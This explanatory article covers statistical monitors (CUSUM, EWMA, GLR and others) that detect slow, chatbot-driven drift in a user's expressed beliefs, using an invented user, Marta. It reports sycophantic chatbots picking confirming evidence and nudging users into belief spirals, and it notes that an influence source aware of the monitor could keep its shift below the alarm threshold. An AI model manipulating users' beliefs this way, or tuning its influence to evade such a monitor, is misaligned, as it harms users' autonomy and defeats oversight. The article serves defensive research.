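# Detecting gradual AI-driven drift in users' beliefs and values with sequential statistics

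## What a belief-drift monitor would watch and how it would raise an alarm

A belief-drift monitor is a statistical procedure that tracks what a person says to an AI system over weeks or months and raises an alarm when the beliefs or values they express seem to have moved away from where they started. The mathematics comes from industrial quality control, where engineers use it to detect when a machine has slipped slightly out of adjustment. No published study appears to have run a complete belief-drift monitor on real users yet, although researchers have studied each of its parts separately.

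An invented user, Marta, discusses assisted dying with the same chatbot every three days for a year, about 120 conversations. After each one, a rater scores her support for legalising it from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favour). In January her scores average 0.10, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) of 0.20, because she is sometimes tired and sometimes argues the other side for the sake of it. The average then rises by 0.01 a month, reaching 0.22 by the end of December. The year's rise is smaller than the usual variation between conversations, so nobody reading a single transcript would notice it.

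Marta probably would not notice either. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) describe drift as a gradual shift from a baseline towards a state that a person would not typically reach alone, and they argue that users are likely to be unaware of it. They suggest that people learn to spot the signs themselves, such as repeatedly rephrasing the same question or growing steadily more certain. A monitor would use a record instead of self-observation. "Drift" has a plainer meaning here than in their paper: any lasting movement of a user's beliefs or values away from their earlier level, whatever the cause. AI-driven drift is the part that the AI system caused.

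In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin and other psychiatrists similarly argue that the risk of harm from chatbot use often builds gradually and seldom appears at a single tipping point. Most safety tests grade the last message of a scripted exchange, and the newer multi-turn tests tend to stop at five turns, while the harmful spirals that clinicians describe can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. The argument rests largely on press reports and clinical cases, which show that such spirals happen but not how common they are. It gets some support from simulations in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), where concerning behaviour by chatbots increased as conversations with simulated users went on. These simulations measured chatbots' behaviour within one conversation,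 so they bear only indirectly on a year of Marta's opinions.

### From a conversation to an alarm

A human rater, or more likely a language model acting as one, reads the text of a conversation and scores how strongly the user expresses the belief in question. The monitor tracks the sequence of these scores, called the score stream. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) collected similar scores for a benchmark of 2,400 dialogues, each spread over 10 to 50 sessions. Three annotators per dialogue scored the user's stance after every session on the same −1 to +1 scale, and they agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the users were fictional, with some dialogues written by annotators and the rest generated by a language model, so this figure doesn't show how accurately anyone can score real people.

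A belief-drift monitor has to measure the user's beliefs rather than flag manipulative language from the chatbot. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which drew on 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems, found that detecting manipulative tactics did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

The monitor then compares each new score with a baseline, an earlier stretch of the same person's scores. It subtracts the baseline average from the new score and divides by the baseline standard deviation, so a result of 1 means "one standard deviation above this person's normal". If Marta's baseline is her first 30 conversations, its average is about 0.115, because she was already drifting during them. About an eighth of her drift is therefore counted as normal. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a severe form of this problem in monitoring the reasoning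 quality of language models in long dialogues, where the decline began at the first turn and left no earlier period to use as a baseline.

The monitor then updates a running statistic with each standardised score and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. A person then reviews the conversations, because the alarm is weak evidence about any individual. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which ran detectors for psychological risk factors on 6,237 chatbot responses, treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of harm and repeated detections as a basis for monitoring over time. Morrin and colleagues would have researchers ask the person directly how certain they feel, whether they still consider counterevidence, and how they slept.

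### Delay and false alarms

The change point is when the process producing the scores changes. In a step change, the average jumps and stays at its new level. Marta's answers might go from 0.10 to 0.22 within a week, for instance, if the provider replaced the model behind her chatbot. In a ramp, the average moves a little with each observation, as hers does in the example. Both shapes are plausible in people. Morrin and colleagues cite psychotherapy researchers who found that patients often shift suddenly, between sessions or within one.

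Two numbers measure how well a monitor works. The mean time to false alarm, written γ, is the average number of observations before the alarm sounds if nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the tradeoff between fast detection and false alarms with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a change too small to see on a plot. With the threshold at 2, their monitor raised an alarm 60 observations after the change, or two months at one observation a day. With the threshold at 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay comes from a single simulated run, and the average delay for so small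 a shift at that threshold is several times longer.

### Two simple tests that fail

A Shewhart chart tests each conversation alone and raises an alarm when the score lies more than three standard deviations from the baseline. It works for large jumps but is nearly useless for Marta, whose average by December is only about half a standard deviation above her baseline. At that distance, roughly one conversation in 155 triggers an alarm, compared with one in 370 if nothing had changed. The chart ignores every earlier score, and the evidence in Marta's case consists entirely of a slight shift in the same direction across many scores.

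Comparing the average of all scores since the baseline with the baseline itself uses all the past data, but testing the difference every day at the usual 5% significance level pushes the overall false-positive rate above 5%. The 5% rate holds for only one look at the data, and each further look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Long Overdue Recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 Article on Sequential Analysis of Trial Data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson explained this to doctors running clinical trials. Ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and holding the overall rate at 5% requires a threshold of 1.07% at each look.

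Daily monitoring involves far more than ten looks. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated surveys in which the true effect was exactly zero and tested after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The ordinary test wrongly declared an effect at least once in about 35% of the simulations. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that this rate can reach 100% if testing continues indefinitely as data accumulate.

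Statisticians have two remedies. Molitor and colleagues use an anytime-valid test, which keeps a running measure of evidence. If there is no effect, the measure's expected value is at most 1 whenever the analyst chooses to stop, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. In their simulations, false positives stayed below 5%. A classical change monitor, the second remedy, will eventually raise a false alarm if left running, so it is designed to control the average spacing between false alarms, γ. It also treats past data differently, because it is meant to catch a change that may begin after a long period without one.

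### Adding up small departures

The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, updates one number after each observation:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k)

Here x is the latest standardised score and k is an allowance subtracted at each step. While nothing has changed, x averages zero and the allowance pulls the sum down. Once x averages more than k, the sum tends to climb, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a set threshold h. Users of the method generally set k at half the shift they want to detect quickly, so k = 0.25 suits a shift of half a standard deviation. A second sum with the signs reversed detects shifts in the other direction.

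The zero in the formula keeps the sum from going negative. Without it, the sum would fall to about −25 after 100 uneventful conversations, and a real change would have to make up that deficit before the monitor could raise an alarm.

The EWMA, or exponentially weighted moving average, keeps a running average that leans towards recent scores:

z(new) = λx + (1 − λ)z(old)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the EWMA uses only the latest score and is the same as the single-score test. With a small λ, past scores affect z for longer, and the EWMA behaves much like a CUSUM. The monitor raises an alarm when z leaves a band around zero. The table shows both procedures run on the same five scores, each starting at zero.

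| Conversation | Score x | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.85 | 0.41 |

The first score is below the allowance and the second is negative, so the CUSUM stays at zero. The third score adds 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, the fourth adds 0.35 and the fifth adds 0.85, bringing the total to 1.85. Neither monitor would raise an alarm yet, because typical CUSUM thresholds are around 5 or higher and the EWMA limits at this weight settle at about 0.98 on either side of the center line.

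Montana State University's course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* give a similar example that ends in an alarm. The largest of the 16 scores is 2.6, so a three-standard-deviation test never raises an alarm. The CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) rises from 0.7 to 2.8, 3.0, 3.6 and 5.1 over the last four scores and raises an alarm at the sixteenth, as does the EWMA.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows how much the memory helps on average by giving the mean number of observations before an alarm for step changes of different sizes. The figures are for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 and an EWMA with λ = 0.2.

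| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-score test | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

With one conversation every three days, the single-score test would take about 15 months to detect a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, while the CUSUM would take just under four months. The CUSUM would also raise fewer false alarms, about one every four years. The single-score test detects very large shifts slightly faster, so practitioners often run it alongside a CUSUM.

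These figures are too optimistic for Marta's case in two ways. They assume a sudden shift, while hers is gradual and stays below half a standard deviation for most of the year. They also assume that scores are independent and that the baseline is known exactly. If her scores rise and fall together for weeks at a time, for example during heavy news coverage of a parliamentary vote, false alarms will come sooner than the table indicates.

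### What an alarm leaves open

If the monitor raises an alarm in November, Marta's words have probably changed, but her beliefs may not have. She may have picked up the chatbot's vocabulary, or stopped voicing doubts that she still has. Morrin and colleagues warn that in the clinical setting nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, and that two users in very different states can produce similar language. The score stream records the beliefs Marta expresses, and inferring what she actually believes is a further step.

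If Marta's belief did change, the chatbot may not have caused the change. In the same year, she may have watched a parent die or followed the parliamentary debate. Her data alone can't show what she would have believed without the chatbot. Estimating that requires comparing her with other users, ideally users randomly assigned to a different system.

The chatbot may also have changed the user's mind by giving her good reasons. Myakala and colleagues distinguish revision, in which new evidence produces the new belief, from change caused by the model's repeated nudging, and note that the two look similar on the surface. Their benchmark tells them apart by logging whether new evidence entered the session. This is a sensible start, but they acknowledge that it treats evidence as simply present or absent, which matters because a chatbot can steer someone by choosing which evidence to show.

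*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how an agreeable chatbot picks examples that fit what the user already suspects. The user takes them for a fair sample and grows more confident with each one, though they carry no new information about the world. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows that even a user who updates perfectly by the rules of probability can spiral into a false belief this way if she assumes the chatbot is impartial. Some of the chatbot's replies in that model can be true, so a reviewer who finds that Marta changed her view step by step, each time after a relevant fact, has not yet shown that she was revising it freely.

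When a user's values shift, there may be no fact to check the new position against. The classification guide in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI assistant, accepts that people naturally refine their values through dialogue. It counts a shift as distortion only if the user does not endorse it or it conflicts with their authentic values. This standard is reasonable but hard to apply, because when Marta endorses the shift in November, her values have already changed. A reviewer would do better to show her what she said in January and the arguments the chatbot left out before asking whether she endorses the change.

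## The fastest possible detection of a sudden shift

Suppose Marta's provider replaces the model behind her chatbot, and her average score jumps from 0.10 to 0.22 and stays there. Her scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, so this is a shift of 0.6 standard deviations. A monitor that raises a false alarm once per 1,000 conversations on average would take about 23 conversations, or ten weeks, to flag it. No other way of processing the same scores can guarantee a shorter average delay without more false alarms. The theory behind this limit, which statisticians developed between the 1950s and the 1980s, assumes well-behaved scores and a shift of known size, so its figures are close to a best case for real users.

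### What counts as fastest

A fair comparison of monitors has to hold the false-alarm rate fixed, because any monitor can detect a shift sooner if it is allowed more false alarms. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, required the mean time to false alarm to be at least γ and defined the best procedure as the one that meets this requirement with the shortest worst-case average delay. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace much of Lorden's early work on change detection to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

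Lorden's measure takes the worst case over both the time of the change and the scores that came before it. If Marta had an unusually low run of scores just before the model was swapped, a running average would start below her baseline and take longer to climb. The measure includes that extra time in the procedure's detection delay.

*Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) uses a milder measure, which still takes the worst change point but averages over the scores that preceded it. *Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) argues that the choice between this measure and Lorden's depends on what triggers the change. Pollak's measure is for changes whose timing is unrelated to the earlier observations, while Lorden's allows the timing to depend on them. Lorden's seems the better fit for a chatbot, which reads what Marta types and might start to influence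 her after a conversation in which she sounded unsure.

### Why the CUSUM is optimal

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954 as a practical tool, without a proof that it was the best one. In its general form, it adds up log-likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a score is its probability if the shift has happened, divided by its probability if it hasn't. A score that is twice as probable after the shift adds log 2, or 0.69, to the sum (logarithms here are natural), and a score that is half as probable subtracts 0.69. For normally distributed scores whose average rises by µ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio of a standardised score x is

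µx − µ²/2 = µ(x − µ/2)

This is µ times the earlier x − k, with k = µ/2, which is why users of the method set the allowance k at half the shift they want to catch. The alarm height h is now in units of log-likelihood, so it equals µ times the height in standard deviations.

Each score lowers the running total by µ²/2 on average before the change, apart from the reset at zero, and raises it by µ²/2 on average afterward. This average gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which measures how much evidence a typical score provides that the change has happened. For a shift of half a standard deviation, D is 0.125, so a typical score multiplies the odds of a change by about 1.13. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, D is 0.005 and the multiplier is about 1.005.

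The alarm height depends on γ. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio accumulated from any given starting point has an expected value of 1, so, as with an anytime-valid test, the chance that it ever reaches e^h is at most 1 in e^h. The CUSUM in effect starts a new test each time it falls back to zero, and each test lasts at least one observation, so a false alarm takes at least e^h observations on average. Setting h = log γ therefore keeps the mean time to false alarm at γ or above. Once a change has happened, the sum climbs by D per score and covers this height in roughly

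log γ / D = 2 log γ / µ²

scores. Since γ enters only through its logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 2.3/D scores to the delay. The size of the shift matters much more, because halving µ roughly quadruples the delay.

Lorden proved that no procedure can improve on log γ / D as γ becomes very large. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that the proof uses an older result about Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Wald's test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum hits an upper or a lower limit, and no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The CUSUM is a chain of such tests, with zero as the lower limit.

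Lorden's result left open whether another procedure might do better at realistic values of γ. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM minimises Lorden's worst-case delay exactly, for every γ. The worst time for a change is when the sum is zero, because a positive sum is already closer to the alarm threshold. The CUSUM starts at zero, so its worst-case delay equals the average delay for a change at the first score, which is easy to calculate.

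The theorem assumes that every additional observation of delay does equal harm. That suits a factory discarding faulty parts, as *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) notes, but if the harm grows fast enough with time, the CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best procedure. If it grows exponentially, a modified CUSUM is optimal. The harm from belief drift might grow this way if each shift makes the next one easier, as in the spirals that clinicians describe, but nobody has established how it accumulates.

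### How long detection takes

The formula 2 log γ / µ² is accurate only when γ is very large for the size of the shift. With γ = 1,000 and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it gives a delay of 1,382 observations, which is longer than the mean time to false alarm. Exact formulas exist for a continuous version of the problem, in which the scores form an unbroken noisy signal (Brownian motion) instead of arriving one at a time. The CUSUM is exactly optimal there too, a result that *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) credits to Shiryaev and Beibel. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give the formulas:

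γ = (2/µ²)(e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2/µ²)(e^−h + h − 1)

For a chosen γ and µ, the first equation gives h, and the second then gives the delay. For µ = 0.5 and γ = 1,000, 2/µ² is 8, so e^h − h − 1 must equal 125, which gives h = 4.874. The delay is then 8 × (0.008 + 3.874), or about 31 scores. The table gives results for other values.

| γ (scores) | Shift µ | Height h | Average delay (scores) | At one score a week | At three scores a week |
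|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.23 | 10 | 10 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 4.87 | 31 | 31 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 3.58 | 83 | 1.6 years | 28 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.09 | 243 | 4.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 10,000 | 1 | 8.52 | 15 | 15 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 7.14 | 49 | 49 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 5.77 | 153 | 2.9 years | 51 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.01 | 605 | 11.6 years | 3.9 years |

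Real scores arrive one at a time, but this hardly affects the delays. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computes the delays for separate scores. For shifts of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, they are 10.25, 30.58 and 242.97 at γ = 1,000, and 14.83, 48.63 and 605.15 at γ = 10,000. The alarm heights do change, because a sum that moves in jumps overshoots them. For a shift of 0.5 at γ = 1,000, a monitor of separate scores needs a height of 4.29 instead of 4.87.

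Halving the shift from 1 to 0.5 triples the delay in the table instead of quadrupling it, because smaller shifts need a lower alarm height for the same γ. Even so, at a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation and γ = 1,000, Moustakides and colleagues found an average delay of 819 observations, so the monitor takes nearly as long to flag the change as to raise a false alarm. A source of influence that knows how the monitor works could deliberately aim for a sub-threshold shift like this.

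The 60-observation delay in Xie and colleagues' simulated run can be compared with a worst-case average delay of about 243 observations, because their threshold of 2 is almost the same as the threshold that gives γ = 1,000 for separate scores.

Scoring more often helps less than the last column suggests. With γ = 1,000, weekly scoring gives one false alarm in 19 years, but scoring three times a week gives one in just over six. Keeping the 19-year spacing at three scores a week requires γ = 3,000. Detection then takes 13 weeks instead of 10 for a shift of half a standard deviation, and 2.5 years instead of 1.6 for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. This is still much faster than weekly scoring, provided the three scores in a week are independent.

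Even with a γ of 1,000, a false alarm can occur within the first 1,000 scores. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, under which early alarms are common. In a year of 120 conversations, a user whose beliefs have not changed has about an 11% chance of triggering a false alarm at γ = 1,000 and about a 1% chance at γ = 10,000. These figures are for a monitor watching one direction, and adding a second sum to watch the other roughly doubles them.

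An operator could also fix the acceptable delay for a given change and then minimise the frequency of false alarms. Mei (2006) reverses the usual problem in this way in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*. If the operator wants to catch a half-standard-deviation shift within three months of weekly scores, the formulas above give a γ of about 74, or one false alarm every 17 months for each user.

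Less noisy scores would make detection much faster, because µ is the shift divided by the standard deviation. If Marta's scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.20, the monitor would flag the model swap in about 8 conversations instead of 23. Better rating could achieve only part of that noise reduction, since some of the variation comes from Marta herself.

### The Bayesian version

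In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev instead treated the change point as random. At each observation, a change that hasn't started yet has a fixed probability ρ of starting. The monitor uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the change has started, and raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. If the assumed ρ is right, no procedure with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

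For a small permitted probability of false alarm α, Veeravalli and Banerjee give the delay as approximately

|log α| / (D + |log(1 − ρ)|)

The second term in the denominator comes from the assumed value of ρ. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation and a ρ of 1%, this term is 0.010 and D is 0.005. Two-thirds of the progress towards an alarm would then come from assuming that changes are common, and one-third from what the user wrote. Nobody knows how often chatbots begin to shift their users' beliefs, so that assumption is a poor basis for flagging someone.

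The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids the problem by letting ρ shrink to zero. Its running statistic is

R(new) = (1 + R(old)) × likelihood ratio of the latest score

The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic adds up the evidence for every possible starting point of the shift, while the CUSUM uses only the starting point that best fits the data. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) distinguishes a monitor that runs once from one that restarts after every alarm. A belief-drift monitor would restart, and for that kind of monitor Shiryaev-Roberts has the shortest average delay if the change comes long after monitoring began.

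Shiryaev-Roberts detects a late change only slightly faster than the CUSUM. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at γ = 1,000, Moustakides and colleagues found that the average delay in detecting a late change was 194 observations for Shiryaev-Roberts and 206 for the CUSUM. In the worst case, Shiryaev-Roberts took 299 and the CUSUM 243. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the two differed by less than one observation for a late change and by under four in the worst case. The CUSUM is the safer default because it is only slightly slower when the change comes late and is faster in the worst case.

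### When the assumptions fail

The optimality proof assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the scores before and after the change. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider this reasonable for the period before the change if changes are rare and there is time to estimate the baseline. But Marta's baseline has 30 conversations, so its estimated average has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations, and the monitor cannot distinguish an error in this average from a real shift.

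In the continuous model, if Marta's true average is one standard error above the estimate, a CUSUM designed for a half-standard-deviation rise at γ = 1,000 gives a false alarm about every 155 observations instead of every 1,000. If her true average is one standard error below the estimate, the CUSUM takes 64 observations to detect a real half-standard-deviation rise, instead of 31. About one user in three would have a baseline error at least this large. A baseline of 120 conversations would halve the standard error, but Marta would need a year to build it, and any drift during that year would become part of the baseline.

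The shape of the distribution matters too. Scores that run from −1 to +1 can't be exactly normal, and a user already near +1 has little room to rise. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe robust tests for such cases. The analyst lists the distributions that seem plausible before the change and those that seem plausible after it, finds the pair, one from each list, that is hardest to tell apart, and runs a CUSUM designed for that pair. Under certain conditions on the lists, this keeps false alarms within the limit for every listed distribution, but it detects easier changes more slowly than a CUSUM designed for them.

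The theory also assumes independent scores. When scores rise and fall together, false alarms come sooner because the sum counts some of the same evidence twice.

The last assumption is that the analyst knows the size of the shift. The textbook CUSUM in the earlier table, designed for a shift of one standard deviation, took 38 observations to catch half a standard deviation. One designed for the smaller shift takes 31 with about as many false alarms. Larger mismatches cost more, as the continuous model shows:

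| Designed for | Actual shift | Delay at γ = 1,000 | Delay at γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 243 | 605 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 327 | 1,490 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 31 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 44 | 87 |

A monitor designed to detect a shift of half a standard deviation subtracts 0.25 from every score. If the actual shift is only 0.1, which is less than the amount subtracted, the sum still tends to fall after the change and reaches the threshold only through a run of high scores. Designing for too small a shift delays detection by far fewer observations than designing for too large a shift.

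### Shifts of unknown size

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) method estimates the size of the shift from the data. After each new score, it considers every possible starting point for a change, finds the shift that best fits the scores since then and calculates the evidence for it. For a change in the average of normally distributed scores, this means adding up the standardised scores since the starting point and dividing by the square root of their number. The monitor raises an alarm if the absolute value of any result exceeds a threshold.

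For the five scores used earlier to illustrate the CUSUM (0.2, −0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.1), the results are:

| Assumed start of change | Sum of scores since then | Number of scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 1.07 |
| Conversation 2 | 2.2 | 4 | 1.10 |
| Conversation 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Conversation 4 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Conversation 5 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.10 |

The best-fitting change starts at the third conversation, with an estimated shift of 2.6/3 = 0.87 standard deviations. Raising an alarm at γ = 1,000 would require a result well above 3, so the evidence is still weak.

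Lorden showed that, as γ grows, a GLR monitor's delay approaches log γ / D for each size of shift, as if the analyst had known the size in advance. The mixture method averages the evidence over a range of possible sizes and has the same property for sizes within that range. Neither result guarantees good performance at moderate γ, because searching over many possible shifts makes a high value more likely to occur by chance. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the robust test can be significantly faster than GLR for some sizes of shift at moderate false-alarm rates.

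Engineers' main complaint about GLR is that it takes a lot of computation. The CUSUM stores only one number, but GLR generally has to check every observation so far as a possible start of the shift, and it repeats this at every step. Engineers therefore often limit it to a window of recent observations. One user's data rarely requires this, since a year of 120 conversations takes only 7,260 checks. A window that is too short could also miss small shifts, because a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes hundreds of scores to detect. If the analyst cares about only a few sizes of shift, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, GLR reduces to running one CUSUM for each size side by side.

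After the alarm, GLR's best-fitting starting point also provides an estimate of when the change began. A reviewer could start with Marta's conversations from that period and check whether the model was updated around then.

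## Detecting a slow, continuing drift: theory, simulations and tests on dialogue

In the original example, Marta's average score rises steadily all year, by 0.001 (0.005 standard deviations) per conversation, rather than jumping. Under ideal conditions, a standard control chart would detect this rise after about 85 conversations (eight and a half months), while raising one false alarm every 14 years. Those conditions are hard to meet, because the analyst must know Marta's baseline exactly and nothing except the chatbot may affect her scores. In the closest practical test so far, which monitored language models rather than people, the monitors missed most of the changes.

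### How evidence builds up on a ramp

Suppose the average rises by b standard deviations with each observation, so that after n observations it stands bn above the baseline. A score whose average has shifted by µ adds µ²/2 to the evidence on average, so the nth score after the change adds b²n²/2. The total after n scores is approximately

b²n³/6

An alarm requires evidence of about log γ. A CUSUM designed for exactly this slope therefore takes roughly

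n = (6 log γ / b²)^(1/3)

observations. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, supply the theory behind the last step. They let the evidence grow along almost any curve and prove that, as γ becomes very large, no procedure can beat the point where the curve reaches log γ. A CUSUM that searches a long enough window of recent observations gets there, provided the analyst knows how the scores behave after the change.

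With γ = 10,000, the formula gives 82 observations for a slope of 0.01, by which time the average has moved 0.8 standard deviations. For a slope of 0.001, it gives 381 observations, by which time the average has moved 0.4 standard deviations. For Marta's slope of 0.005, it gives 130 conversations, or 13 months.

Halving the size of a step change roughly quadruples the detection delay, but halving the slope of a gradual drift lengthens it by only about 60%, because the drift keeps growing until it is detected. A slower drift triggers the alarm later, but after a smaller total movement.

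All this assumes that the drift continues until the alarm. If a drift of 0.01 standard deviations per conversation stopped after 25 conversations, the total shift would be a quarter of a standard deviation. The monitor would then have to detect a small step, which takes about 150 conversations at γ = 10,000.

A drift that fades is even harder to detect. Liang and colleagues show that detection remains possible if the evidence per observation shrinks slowly enough, but breaks down if it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This happens, for example, when a shift starts at half a standard deviation and fades in proportion to 1/√n. The total evidence after n observations is then only about 0.125 log n, so reaching a threshold of log 1,000 would take about 10²⁴ observations. If a chatbot's influence wears off between conversations, a monitor has to catch it early, because later observations add too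 little evidence.

### Checking the formula against published delays

The formula is a first-order calculation, and the equivalent one for step changes was badly wrong for small shifts. Statisticians have computed delays under linear drift directly since the early 1990s. *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, Knoth's documentation for a statistics package, reproduces figures that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009. An ARL, or average run length, is the mean number of observations before an alarm. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* gives the matching EWMA figures. All the charts in the table detect drift in only one direction and have a γ of about 1,730.

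| Slope b | Formula | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 564 | 345 | 470 | 317 | 440 |
| 0.001 | 355 | 231 | 317 | 215 | 297 |
| 0.005 | 121 | 87 | 112 | 84 | 106 |
| 0.01 | 76 | 57 | 69 | 56 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

The formula's predicted delays are close for steep slopes but too long for gentle ones. At a slope of 0.001, ordinary charts not designed for ramps detect the drift more than 100 observations sooner than the formula predicts, probably because log γ overstates the evidence needed for an alarm at realistic values of γ. For step changes, Liang and colleagues give a more accurate approximation that subtracts a constant from log γ, which shortens the predicted delay most when evidence accumulates slowly. The delays of 82 and 381 for γ = 10,000 are therefore probably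 too long as well, especially the 381.

Marta's slope corresponds to the 0.005 row of the table. The best chart in that row takes 84 conversations to flag the drift, by which time her average has risen from 0.10 to about 0.18. The settings matter much more than the choice between CUSUM and EWMA. The charts with long memories (k = 0.25 or λ = 0.035) flag her drift about two to three months before the others in the table.

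In two older sets of results, EWMA charts also detected slow drift sooner with a smaller λ. In Gan's 1991 figures, also in Knoth, the delay for charts with γ = 500 at a slope of 0.001 falls from 289 observations with λ = 0.676 to 185 with λ = 0.047. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), by Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, compared five kinds of chart. For a slope of 0.0056 and γ = 465, the EWMA chart took 77 observations with λ = 0.133 and 103 with λ = 0.5.

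Gan's figures also show that detection stops being useful when drift is very slow. At a slope of 0.0001, his best chart took 424 observations on average to raise an alarm, against 500 with no drift. A user drifting at that rate would move only about 0.04 standard deviations before the average alarm, so this is a sub-threshold shift for a monitor with that γ.

### Fitting a slope instead of a step

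The GLR method can fit a ramp as easily as a step. For each possible starting point, it multiplies the first score from that point on by 1, the second by 2 and so on, adds the products and divides by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. On the five scores used earlier (0.2, −0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.1), the best-fitting ramp and the best-fitting step both start at the third conversation. The ramp's result is 1.44 and the step's is 1.50, so we can't use these scores to tell which shape the drift has.

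*The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, compared the two versions on true linear drifts. Over a wide range of slopes, the ramp version detected the drift sooner and estimated its start more accurately. It also does not need the slope in advance and estimates it at the alarm, so a reviewer could see how fast Marta has been moving. Choi and Lee (2014), in *GLR Charts for Simultaneously Monitoring a Sustained Shift and a Linear Drift*, built a single chart that tests for both shapes. It performed better overall than CUSUM charts across many shift sizes and slopes, and seems the sensible choice when the shape of the change is unknown.

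GLR's advantage isn't guaranteed at practical settings, however. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, studied changes that vary at first and then settle at a stable level. They proved that GLR beats the other two charts for almost every final level as γ grows without limit. But they also simulated the charts at a γ of about 870. The CUSUM needed 7.8 observations to detect a change settling at 1.25 standard deviations, and GLR needed at least 9.3. For a change settling at 0.125, the CUSUM needed 325 and GLR about 380. A Cuscore chart, which weights scores by an expected pattern of change, needed only 184 for the smaller change, because Han and Tsung had designed it for a low final level. Their changes settle within a few observations, so these results apply better to small steps than to a year-long ramp.

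### Which baseline to compare with

The published detection delays apply when the analyst knows the baseline. In practice, the analyst has to estimate it from the user's own scores, and which scores they use can determine whether the monitor detects a slow drift at all.

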